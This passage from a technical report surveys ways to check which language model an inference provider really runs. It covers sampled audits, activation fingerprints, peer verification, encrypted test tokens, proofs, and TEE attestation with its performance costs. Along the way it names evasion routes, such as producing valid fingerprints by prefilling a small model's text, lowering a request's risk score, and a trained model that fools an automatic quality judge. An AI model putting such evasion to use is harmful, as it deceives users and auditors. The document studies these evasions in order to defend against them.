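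This reasoning fits the substitutions that researchers have found so far. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave output statistically incompatible with the official weights. A difference that persistent should show up in a modest sample. Sampling can also reveal honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's own inference service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

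### How many replies to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of a provider's replies is false and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on an honest reply, so the chance of finding at least one false reply is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of replies are false and the auditor checks 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. The same 95% takes 29 checks if 10% of replies are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many replies the provider sends out. At the 1% rate, 300 are enough for thirty thousand replies or thirty million.

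These figures assume that the check makes no errors. If it catches only half of the false replies, the auditor needs about 600 checks instead of 300. False alarms cause more trouble, because the chance of at least one grows with every reply checked. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest replies, an honest provider would have at least one reply rejected in 95% of 300-reply audits. The auditor therefore needs a check with far fewer false alarms, or a rule that allows a few failed checks.

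The provider must also send its replies, along with a commitment to the evidence that the check will use, before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could rerun the selected prompts on the advertised model after the draw and replace its records with the new results. The draw must use randomness that the provider can't predict or influence, because a provider that knew which replies the auditor would check could run the advertised model for those alone.

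Random checks do little against a rare, targeted substitution. If the provider falsifies one patient's summary among a million replies, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. A penalty may not deter the provider either if it would gain more from the false summary than it would lose. A doctor worried about this needs evidence about the particular summary, preferably before acting on it.

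### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

An auditor also needs a way to tell whether a sampled reply is false. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 of them just before the model picks a token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest and their positions, and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The resulting fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, while the full lists for 32 tokens would take up 262 kilobytes.

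The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass and compares the results. Rounding prevents an exact match but disturbs small values most, so TOPLOC uses the largest values and allows some error. In the 16-bit tests, a reply failed if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differed, or if the mantissas (the digits) of the remaining values differed by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median.

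Ong and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 prompts. The check accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from the other three. It also rejected every reply written under hidden instructions, such as one to always praise tacos. However, they set the thresholds after looking at error statistics from their own experiments, so the perfect score may overstate the check's accuracy. Even with no false alarms in 2,000 honest replies, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.15%. At that rate, a 300-reply audit of an honest provider would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm.

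Quantisation is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail on changes this subtle. Their own fingerprint compresses all the activations at a position with a random projection, and they calibrate the test for each model. The test distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly with just two tokens.

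A provider can get around both kinds of fingerprint by generating the reply with a small model, then running the advertised model over the finished text to produce valid fingerprints. This still saves money, because prefill costs less than decode. The fingerprints therefore show only that the advertised model processed the text.

Karvonen and colleagues close the loophole with a second method, which checks the tokens themselves. Many model servers pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and checker share the random seed, they add the same numbers and agree on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the checker measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Text from a small model should show such gaps often.

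This method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly with 300 tokens. The doctor's summary is longer than that, but the tests drew their tokens from many replies, not one. A subtler change, storing the model's record of the conversation so far at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider doesn't have to compute or send anything extra, but the checker needs the weights and a GPU, as with TOPLOC. Only the developer and any auditor with access to the weights can therefore check a closed model.

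### Paying strangers to check one another

Some services run open models on GPUs that belong to strangers, and the network has no obvious auditor. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) pays the participants to check one another. A scheduler randomly assigns one machine to produce the reply and several others to verify it, and outsiders can audit the assignment. The first machine signs a commitment to its hidden states, the activations that pass between parts of the model. The verifiers rerun the finished text in prefill and compare their hidden states with the committed ones.

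Since most replies are honest, a lazy verifier could skip the work, approve everything and collect the fee. VeriLLM therefore requires each verifier to commit to its own hidden states too. A program on a blockchain chooses random positions only after the verifiers have committed, and they must reveal their hidden states at those positions. A verifier whose values are too far from the first machine's loses a deposit. Machines also receive verification jobs in the same format as ordinary requests, so they cannot easily tell the two apart and adjust their effort.

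Wang and colleagues compared the hidden states of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. About 3% of the 3,584 values had different exponents, compared with about 17% when the NVIDIA machine ran a quantised copy. A full check requires this share to be below 5%, which separates the two cases. It also requires more than 80% of the values with matching exponents to have close mantissas. The unquantised run reached 80.7%, and the quantised copy reached 24%. Because the unquantised run passed so narrowly, an honest run on another pair of machines might well fail.

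VeriLLM's error rates are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that four of six verifiers must agree, that each has an 80% chance of being honest, and that numerical or guessing errors have a 1% chance of occurring. The network then accepts an honest verifier's result at least 92.6% of the time and a dishonest verifier's result at most 12.5% of the time. The first version of VeriLLM relied on each job having at least one honest verifier, who could call for a zero-knowledge proof in a dispute. A later version assumes that a majority of verifiers across the network are honest, and sends disputes to a new set of verifiers.

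Every verifier needs the weights of the part of the model it checks. Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, but their formula gives that figure only if the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. The doctor sends a long history and gets back a short summary, so a verifier would save much less.

### Following one random path

In the protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the verifier needs only a published commitment to the weights, not its own copy of them. The provider runs the model and commits to every activation. The verifier then picks a random value in the output, and the provider reveals that value, the activations in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the value, picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check one layer further back, until it reaches the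 prompt.

Checking a path works better than isolated checks because similar models differ mainly in their later layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass even if the output was wrong. The path also ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, and the verifier took 12.4 milliseconds to check a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. The full proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run on the same machine. To test whether a path would expose a substitute model, Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of the model with its base version on 25 texts. The activations differed by at least 0.013 in every block, a difference they consider large enough to detect reliably. They also tried to forge activations that fitted both the real weights and a false output. None of about 3.5 million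 paths through the forgeries came close to passing.

These results support what the paper calls other-model soundness, meaning the check catches a provider that runs a noticeably different model. Full soundness would also cover a provider that makes up arbitrary activations, a problem Anchuri and colleagues leave unsolved for language models. For example, a cheating provider might confine the inconsistency to one value in a layer of 4,096. A random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that value, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it.

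Like Solberg's unmasked proofs, each check also reveals some of the weights, so the protocol in this form suits only open models.

### Hiding test questions in an encrypted prompt

If the prompt is encrypted, a provider cannot recognize test questions and handle only those honestly. Pal and colleagues observed that users of this kind of private inference can therefore add a check with little extra overhead.

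The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt, with instructions that stop them and the real tokens from influencing each other. The provider processes the encrypted prompt and returns the model's scores for every possible next token at each position. The user compares the scores for the test tokens with a table of correct scores, which a trusted party has computed in advance from the public weights. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, honest runs differed by at most 10.91 in total across all the scores. One further training step changed the scores by at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 15 to 20.

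With a 100-token prompt, a provider has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three positions. But some encryption methods let it see each token's position, though not the token itself. It could then process a random half of the positions, invent the rest, and still pass about one time in eight.

A second version of the protocol counters this by mixing one of 100 secret noise patterns into the real tokens. The user checks that a small trained program can recover the pattern from the output at every position. A provider that skips a position has at most a 1% chance of matching the pattern there. The program is right about 99% of the time, which is too low when every position must pass. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts.

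Pal and colleagues ran private inference by splitting the encrypted work between two computers. They estimate that their method is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, but a 100-token reply from Llama-2-7B still took 38 minutes. The method also assumes that the two computers' owners do not collude, since together they could read the prompt. The check adds little computation only for someone who wants the privacy anyway. A trusted execution environment could provide that privacy with much less delay, and the hidden tokens would then offer some protection against a forged attestation, as long as the prompt stayed secret.

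### A quick attested answer, open to challenge

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also combines hardware with other checks, for blockchain applications that act on a model's replies. A model server in a trusted execution environment decrypts the prompt, computes the reply and produces a quote that covers hashes of both. The user checks the quote and can accept the reply provisionally after about half a second.

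The reply becomes final only after a challenge period, during which anyone who reruns the prompt and gets a different answer can put down a deposit and dispute the result. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one layer of the model, then to one operation, which a program on the blockchain recomputes. A provider that loses forfeits its own deposit. The system also requires zero-knowledge proofs at random, with a suggested rate of about 1%. An attacker who had stolen a processor's signing key could forge the quote, but a challenge or a proof could still expose the false reply.

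Chan and colleagues express a cheat's expected profit as

(1 − *P*) · *G* − *P* · *L*,

where *P* is the chance of being caught, *G* the gain from an undetected false reply and *L* the deposit at stake. If *P* is 1%, the deposit must exceed 99 times the gain. The random proofs provide less than that, because the published procedure selects about 1% of batches and then proves one reply from each. In batches of 100, a particular false reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, and the deposit would have to be about 10,000 times the gain.

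Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from challengers. They need the unencrypted prompt, but the user encrypted it so that only the protected environment could read it. They also have to reproduce the reply exactly, despite rounding differences.

Chan and colleagues simulated the H100 GPUs and used NVIDIA's published figures to model the slowdown. The average delay of 0.8 seconds, the 1,400-fold speedup over full proofs and the claim of 99% of a centralised service's throughput all depend on that model. The average delay also seems to leave out the random proofs. The paper gives 1,200 seconds for a full proof, so proving 1% of replies would add 12 seconds to the average. The cost of $0.07 per query comes from a simulated copy of the Ethereum blockchain.

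Chan and colleagues report training a model with 8 billion weights to score well with an automatic judge of answer quality. The judge gave it 0.89 and a model with 70 billion weights 0.91, but people rated them 0.52 and 0.88, respectively. Scoring the quality of replies takes about as little effort as any available check, but a provider can train a model to fool it.

The paper suggests relying on attestation alone for a one-cent query and requiring a proof for every thousand-dollar trade. Virani generalizes this by giving each request a risk score based on the money at stake, the opportunities for attack and the sensitivity of the data. Low scores lead to attestation, middling ones to a challenge period and high ones to a full proof. For BERT-Base, a small language model, Virani estimates that this would cut blockchain fees by 61% compared with proving every request. The results for the 7-billion-weight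 LLaMA model are projections. The scheme also lets a cheat target the scoring, since lowering a request's score gets it a weaker check.

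## What each approach costs in speed and hardware

Virani's scheme reserves full proofs for the riskiest requests because they take far more computing resources than attestations. Supporters of the hardware approach go further and argue that it adds almost no overhead, while proofs demand too much computation to be practical. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) notes that NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput" in confidential mode on its Blackwell GPUs but does not publish the measurements. Anchuri and colleagues call existing proofs prohibitively slow, at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

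Supporters of cryptographic proof say its overhead is shrinking. Ron Rothblum, writing for the proof company Succinct, estimates that proving an arbitrary program takes ten thousand to a million times as much computation as running it. FlashProve, which handles only language models, needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing. Based on figures in Infobae, it proves tokens about 5,700 times as fast as VerInf did on the same model, though the two may have used different hardware.

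*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a plan published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limits overhead by checking random samples from records that the provider has already committed to, instead of requiring proof of every reply. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice, to adopt if they mature.

### Where confidential mode loses time

The GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, and measured 99.8% of the normal speed. Since the GPU's memory is unencrypted, the slowdown comes from passing data and commands between chips.

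On the B300, encrypting data in software for the staging buffer cut the transfer speed from CPU to GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Programs normally make up for slow transfers by running several at once, but Yin and Wang found that transfers within one session between a program and the GPU now run one at a time. With 16 parallel streams of tiny copies, each copy took 39 microseconds on average, compared with 40 for a single stream.

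During decode, only a few kilobytes move per token, so transfer speed matters less than time spent waiting. After each step, the GPU copies the new token to the CPU, which schedules the next step. Normally the CPU can prepare the next step while the copy is in progress. Verma and Drean explain that in confidential mode, requesting the copy can block the CPU until the copy finishes, which leaves the GPU idle. Model servers can avoid this by handling the copy in a separate thread.

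Because of the blocked copies, an optimisation that normally speeds up inference can slow it down. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, overlaps these tasks by default. Yin and Wang found that the overlap saves about 3 milliseconds per step in normal mode but adds about 4 in confidential mode. Turning it off recovered 57% of the lost speed.

**GPU kernel launches.** The CPU sends a command to launch each unit of GPU work, called a kernel. In confidential mode, the command travels over an encrypted channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 3.45 microseconds per launch on a B200 in normal mode and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. A decode step can need hundreds of launches.

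The remedy is a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of launches so that the CPU can replay them with one command. Asad and Grunseid built an artificial decode step with 181 launches. Without a graph, the step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode, but with one it took only 1.04 times as long. The extra 12 microseconds per launch account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that confidential mode added without the graph, so launches were probably not the only cause of the slowdown.

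The two teams also disagree about what slows vLLM. Asad and Grunseid ran a Qwen model with 9 billion weights on a B200, in batches of eight requests. Confidential mode lengthened each decode step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and they attribute the whole difference to about 185 launches. Yin and Wang traced 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 small copies, which took 44 times as long as usual. Yin and Wang timed the individual calls, which is more direct evidence than dividing a delay by the time per launch. But the teams used different models and GPUs, so both could be right about their own tests.

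Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds 10% to 18% lower, depending on the method, over encrypted NVLink connections between four B200 GPUs. The slowdown was greater for small messages, whose delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to small messages on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, so encryption may not be the main reason for the delay. They suspect a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

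### Why large batches and long replies hide the cost

Many of these delays are fixed amounts per step, so they slow longer steps by a smaller percentage. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to a step of 4.51 milliseconds, or about 50%. A larger batch produces more tokens per step and makes the step longer. If the step took 15 milliseconds, the same delay would add about 15%.

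Long replies help for a different reason. When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs must exchange intermediate results for the whole prompt during prefill and wait for this traffic. During decode, they exchange results for only one token per request at a time, and they can do much of this while reading weights from memory.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of confidential mode on eight B200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. Each prompt had 1,024 tokens, and the server handled 32 requests at once. Confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens produced per second) by 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens, 10.1% for 512, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. These figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. Repeated runs at 2,048 tokens gave a loss of about 3%. The doctor's 500-token summary is close to the 512-token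 case, where the loss was about 10%.

The effect of a longer prompt depends on how the provider divides the model. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer and the GPUs combine their results layer by layer. MiniMax-M2.7, with its attention work split this way between two GPUs, lost 9.0% on prompts of 4,000 tokens and 14.5% on prompts of 32,000. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights, whose attention work was not split between GPUs, lost 11.1% on the shorter prompts and 1.9% on the longer ones. A service that summarises long patient histories would therefore do better without splitting the attention work.

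### The benchmarks

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) put the loss from confidential computing on Hopper GPUs at under 5% to 7% for most requests. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger losses on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud, equal to 15.0% and 17.5% of normal throughput. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential figure.

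The table shows each loss as a share of the throughput of the same type of GPU with confidential mode off. SGLang is another open-source model server.

| Source | GPU | Model, software and load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper | Most requests | Under 5–7% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
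| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted SGLang, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, vLLM | 13–14% |
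| Yin and Wang | B300 | Two mixtures of experts, vLLM | 25–28% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |

Much of the variation in slowdown comes from software. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with three model servers, and a larger model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s. Confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by as little as 1% with software that NVIDIA had adapted to it. With plain vLLM, the increase was about 30% under heavy load and over 100% when the server had few requests, which means replies appeared at less than half their usual speed.

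Asad and Grunseid's best and worst single-GPU results come from models of very different sizes, so the gap between them isn't due to software alone. The larger model has longer steps, which hide more of the fixed overhead. But in a single-GPU test, the adapted software cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal mode, so the software probably accounts for most of the improvement.

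A faster GPU can lose a larger percentage of its speed, because its calculations take less time while the transfers take as long as before. Yin and Wang report that vLLM lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on a B300. The B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, so this comparison is only approximate. Most of their figures come from single runs.

The measured slowdown also depends on load. The B300 lost only 1.1% at 1.19 requests per second because it had spare capacity, so that result is little help in estimating how many GPUs a busy service would need. Wang, Waqas and Smith overloaded their H100 by sending Mistral-7B ten requests per second, although the same GPU completed at most about 1.5 in a second test. The average wait for the first token was 280 seconds in normal mode and 341 in confidential mode, most of which must have been queueing. Their throughput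 figures are still useful as a measure of full capacity. They advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the results because their employers sell confidential computing for AI. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, and Yin and Wang for Phala. All three teams published large performance losses as well as small ones, which makes their results more credible. However, the smallest losses were measured on software that specialists had adapted, so a hospital that installs a standard model server should not expect them.

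None of these tests covers a service spread over many machines. Large providers often run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the intermediate data directly from one machine's GPUs to the other's. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this direct route, so the data has to pass through the CPUs and their staging buffers. They did not measure the effect on speed.

Starting a server can also take longer. On the B300, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with the default software. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by loading the weights through several sessions at once. The difference would matter mainly to providers that often restart servers or switch models.

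### What FlashProve's ratio compares

Anthropic compared the GPU time per token of FlashProve's prover on one H100 with that of vLLM on eight. According to Help Net Security, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The ratio rises because vLLM is more efficient under heavy load. At 110 proved tokens per second, these ratios imply that vLLM processed roughly 7,900 to 10,300 tokens per second on each GPU.

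Ticong's baseline is prompt processing alone, which leaves out decode, usually a much larger use of GPU time per token. Prompt processing is the closest match for the prover's single pass over the finished text, but a provider also has to generate the reply. If reading the prompt and generating the reply together took four times as much GPU time as one pass over the finished text, proving would take about 18 to 24 times as much GPU time as serving. That multiple is smaller than the one against prompt processing alone, although the proof itself would take the same amount of GPU time.

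The ratio also understates the overhead of proving because it counts only GPU time. It leaves out the prover's CPU cores and memory, the user's download and checking time, and any slowdown from serving the integer version of the model, which strict proofs require.

In this comparison, vLLM ran a version of the model with 8-bit floating-point weights, while the prover ran an integer version built from 4-bit weights.

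### A budget for 100 GPU-hours

Suppose a provider spends 100 GPU-hours on work comparable to FlashProve's baseline. The options would add roughly the following:

| Option | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Confidential mode with a 1–3% loss | 1–3 |
| Confidential mode with the H100 losses of 15.0–17.5% | 18–21 |
| Proof of every request | 7,000–9,500 |
| Proof of one request in 1,000 | 7–9.5 |

Proving every request is impractical for an ordinary service. A provider with 100 busy GPUs would need thousands more to keep up with the proofs. Proving one request in 1,000 adds more overhead than well-tuned confidential mode but less than confidential mode on the H100. To cut proving time to 1 to 3 hours, the provider could prove only between one request in 2,300 and one in 9,500.

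The low figure for confidential mode understates the slowdown in this comparison, because Asad and Grunseid measured it on replies of 2,048 tokens. FlashProve's baseline is almost all prefill, where traffic between GPUs adds more delay. Asad and Grunseid's closest test to that workload, with 256-token replies, showed a loss of 14.4%, which would add about 17 hours.

The time estimate for sampled proofs also depends on batching. Razzaq reports that FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second in a batch of 24 requests but only 17 with a single request. Proving each sampled request on its own would therefore take about 45 to 61 hours instead of 7 to 9.5. A provider that samples one request in 1,000 has to wait for about 24,000 requests to fill a batch. A large service receives that many quickly, but a small clinic's server might take weeks, and the doctor would have no proof in the meantime.

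Even at equal cost, a sample of proofs would not keep prompts private, as confidential mode is meant to.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

A fair test would run one open model on the same GPUs with the same requests in normal mode, in confidential mode and with proofs. Llama 4 Maverick would suit this test because FlashProve already supports it, although the proof would limit each request to 1,024 tokens. The testers would need to count all GPU time, including decode, and report CPU time and memory separately. They should also run confidential mode with both stock and adapted software, since the choice of software has made more difference than any other.

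To test sampled proofs, a team would need to replay a real service's traffic, draw the sample after the replies had gone out, and record how long each proof took to arrive. To test hardware attestation, it would need a service that spans several machines, for which no public figure exists yet. The team should have no commercial stake in the results. If confidential mode still lost 15% or more under those conditions, proving one request in 1,000 could be the lower-overhead way to check which model a provider runs. If the loss stayed near 3%, the provider would have to accept a much smaller sample for proofs to have comparable overhead.

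## Does attestation identify the model that answered?

Comparing the overhead of attestation and proof makes sense only if both can show which model a provider ran. A proof ties the reply directly to the weights. An attestation quote covers the code that a trusted execution environment (TEE) loaded at start-up, but the TEE usually loads the weights later. Suppose the doctor's summary service runs vLLM in a confidential virtual machine. A valid quote can show that the doctor is connected to an unmodified copy of vLLM, but vLLM will serve any compatible weights that the operator puts on its disk.

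### From measurement to signed reply

The developer has to add several links before a quote supports the claim that particular weights produced a particular reply:

1. The measured software contains the expected hash of the weights and refuses to load anything else.
2. The software creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the quote includes a hash of the public key.
3. For each request, the software signs the hash of the weights together with the full prompt, the reply and the client's nonce.
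4. The client checks the quote and the signature, then compares the hash of the weights with that of the advertised model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing models inside TEEs, follows much the same pattern. The TEE hashes the model and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, it issues an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result for every reply. Its signature also covers the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model. Without that, a provider could save money by secretly telling the right model to keep its answers short.

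The key has to stay inside the TEE because a dishonest provider could sign a false record with an ordinary key. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing requests and replies that pass through intermediaries, accepts this limit of ordinary keys.

An encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE shows the doctor where a summary came from when it arrives, without a signature. But both ends share the same encryption keys, so the doctor could have made up the exchange, and an auditor would have no reason to believe a saved copy. A signed reply solves this problem. NEAR AI signs replies and lets users verify the signatures, and Phala's *Private Inference* service returns a signed receipt with an attestation report for its gateway.

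### Weights that load after the measurement

Providers often keep weights on a separate disk so that they can use the same software image for many models. Tinfoil (2026), which sells private inference, describes how it ties that disk to the quote. It divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The 32-byte final hash goes into Linux's start-up options, which the measurement covers. Each time the model server reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the final hash. If the result doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but each hash in the tree covers 128 items from the level below, so the path takes four steps.

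Checking every read prevents the host from swapping the files after a check but before the software loads them. In Tinfoil's worst-case test, the checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, inference runs at full speed, but dm-verity no longer checks them, so the user relies on the GPU's isolation to keep them unchanged.

The hash identifies only the weights file. A model server can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it loads them, so the measurement must also cover the server's settings. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a settings file that lists the hash of the weights, the model server's container image and the version of the operating system. Linux's start-up options include a hash of this settings file, and the machine checks the file against that hash before it starts the model server.

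A settings file can leave blanks for the operator to fill in. If the measurement covers the file but not the values in the blanks, the quote stays the same whatever the operator enters, so a reviewer has to work out what each blank controls.

An administrator might also replace a program after start-up, which would not change the launch measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a Linux feature that hashes files as the machine accesses them and adds the hashes to a TDX runtime register or its equivalent. Tinfoil instead makes the disks that hold its software and weights read-only.

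### Gateways and updates

Many services have a gateway that checks the customer's account and forwards the prompt to a model server. If only the gateway runs in a TEE, it could forward the prompt to an ordinary server running any model, and the gateway's quote and signature would still be valid. The gateway's measured code therefore has to verify the model server's quote and forward the prompt only if the check passes.

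Tinfoil's gateway, which the company calls a router, contains a fixed list that matches each model name to a public repository of settings and releases. Tinfoil can't change the list without changing the router's measurement. Tinfoil's ordinary servers supply only the addresses of model servers, and the router verifies each server before using it.

The operator can also update the model after the attestation but before the request. Suppose the doctor's software checks a quote at nine o'clock and the operator restarts the server with a new model at ten. On a direct connection, the software would notice, because the restart destroys the old private key and the new key needs a new quote. If the doctor connects through a gateway, that connection stays open while the model server behind the gateway changes.

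Tinfoil's router repeats its checks periodically and whenever a model server's key changes, but it accepts whatever measurement appears in the repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same model name, and the router would accept it without any change to the router's own measurement. The new release would be public, and the router lists the releases it is using, but the doctor's software would have to check that list against the release it expects.

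### Relating a hash to source code

A client also needs a trustworthy value to compare each hash with. For open weights, anyone can download the published files, run Tinfoil's packaging tool and see whether the result matches. For closed weights, an unchanged hash shows that the provider is still serving the same file, but outsiders can't tell which model the file contains.

Closed software has the same problem. Imamura points out that a client with only a hash can confirm that software with that hash is running, but not whether it has a backdoor. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for gateways in TEEs, therefore treats a measurement as evidence of good code only if it can be traced to audited source code that others can rebuild.

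A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Compilers can produce slightly different files from the same source, so developers have to fix the version of every tool. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS reports that it rebuilt the enclave that signs Intel's TDX quotes, and that its hash matched that of Intel's signed version. CENSUS couldn't do the same for the TDX module, because in April 2025 Intel offered no instructions or tools for rebuilding it.

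A public transparency log addresses the risk that a provider gives one customer a special version of the software. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If clients accept only software that appears in the log, the provider can't target one customer without leaving a public record. Tinfoil has GitHub's servers build each release and record its expected measurements in a log run by Sigstore, a project for signing software. Tinfoil's client software checks the attestation quote against those measurements. The log doesn't show that the code is harmless, so someone still has to read the code.

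For companies that won't publish their source, Imamura proposes using two more TEEs. One compiles the secret source and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the compiled program's measurement. The other runs security tests on the same source and signs the results. Clients then need to inspect only the compiling and testing tools. In Imamura's prototype, an SGX enclave ran a security scanner on Python code. A company could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so clients would have to specify in advance which tests they require.

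### Cloud firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild

A provider that rents machines from a large cloud usually has to accept the cloud's firmware. The firmware runs first and helps record hashes of what loads after it. Malicious firmware could load altered software and record the hashes that the client expects, so trust in every later hash, including the hash of the weights, depends on trust in the firmware.

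CENSUS tested confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud and used Google's tool to match the firmware measurement in a TDX quote. A match shows that the machine started the firmware Google intended. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the compiled firmware but not its source, and builds it with internal tools. Outsiders can therefore disassemble the firmware but cannot rebuild it. Google's host software also gives each virtual machine tables describing its hardware. These can contain code that reads and writes the machine's private memory, and Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables.

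Microsoft has published source code for the layer of its software that MRTD measures on Azure, but according to the same post, nobody outside the company can rebuild the layer or match the source to the running copy. This layer also manages the virtual security chip that records the customer's start-up measurements. A model owner on Azure therefore relies on Microsoft software it cannot verify to learn what its own machine loaded.

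### Which links real services provide

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry run by Andrew Miller, tests such services every day. A program requests each provider's attestation evidence, runs automatic checks and publishes the results. The snapshot from 13 May 2026 has 22 entries from four providers: NEAR AI, RedPill, Tinfoil and Venice.

Half of the entries contain no evidence to assess. Some requests timed out, and others named models that the provider no longer recognised. All six Tinfoil entries were blank or showed connection errors, although the registry's manual review gave Tinfoil one of its better ratings. Blank entries are therefore weak evidence against a provider. The other 11 entries had these results:

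| Automatic check | Entries that passed |
|---|---|
| The evidence includes the client's fresh nonce | 11 of 11 |
| The CPU's TDX quote is valid | 11 of 11 |
| The quote covers the service's public key | 11 of 11 |
| The GPU has attested | 9 of 11 |
| The evidence covers a hash of the settings file | 7 of 11 |
| The model server behind the gateway has attested | 0 of 11 |

Seven entries failed the last check. The other four had no result, in some cases because the service has no separate gateway. One of the seven, a GLM-5 model sold by Venice, was still the only entry to pass overall, apparently because the registry doesn't require this check for that type of service. None of the automatic checks covers a hash of the weights, so passing all of them would not identify the model.

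Some of the passes may also be weaker than they look, because the registry relies on Phala's checking software, which read signed results from NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation services without verifying the signatures. The *Private inference* page from Chutes, another provider, warns customers about a similar mistake, telling them not to call evidence an attestation unless they have validated the quote.

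On 5 May, the registry found that every model RedPill listed under Phala's name ran on a developer version of the operating system. This version included a remote log-in program, and a start-up script gave full administrative access to anyone holding a key the operator supplied. The launch measurement covered the script but not the key, so a user could see that the operator was able to log in but not whether anyone had. Someone with that access could replace the model without changing the measurement. The production version has no remote log-in, but RedPill had not switched to it.

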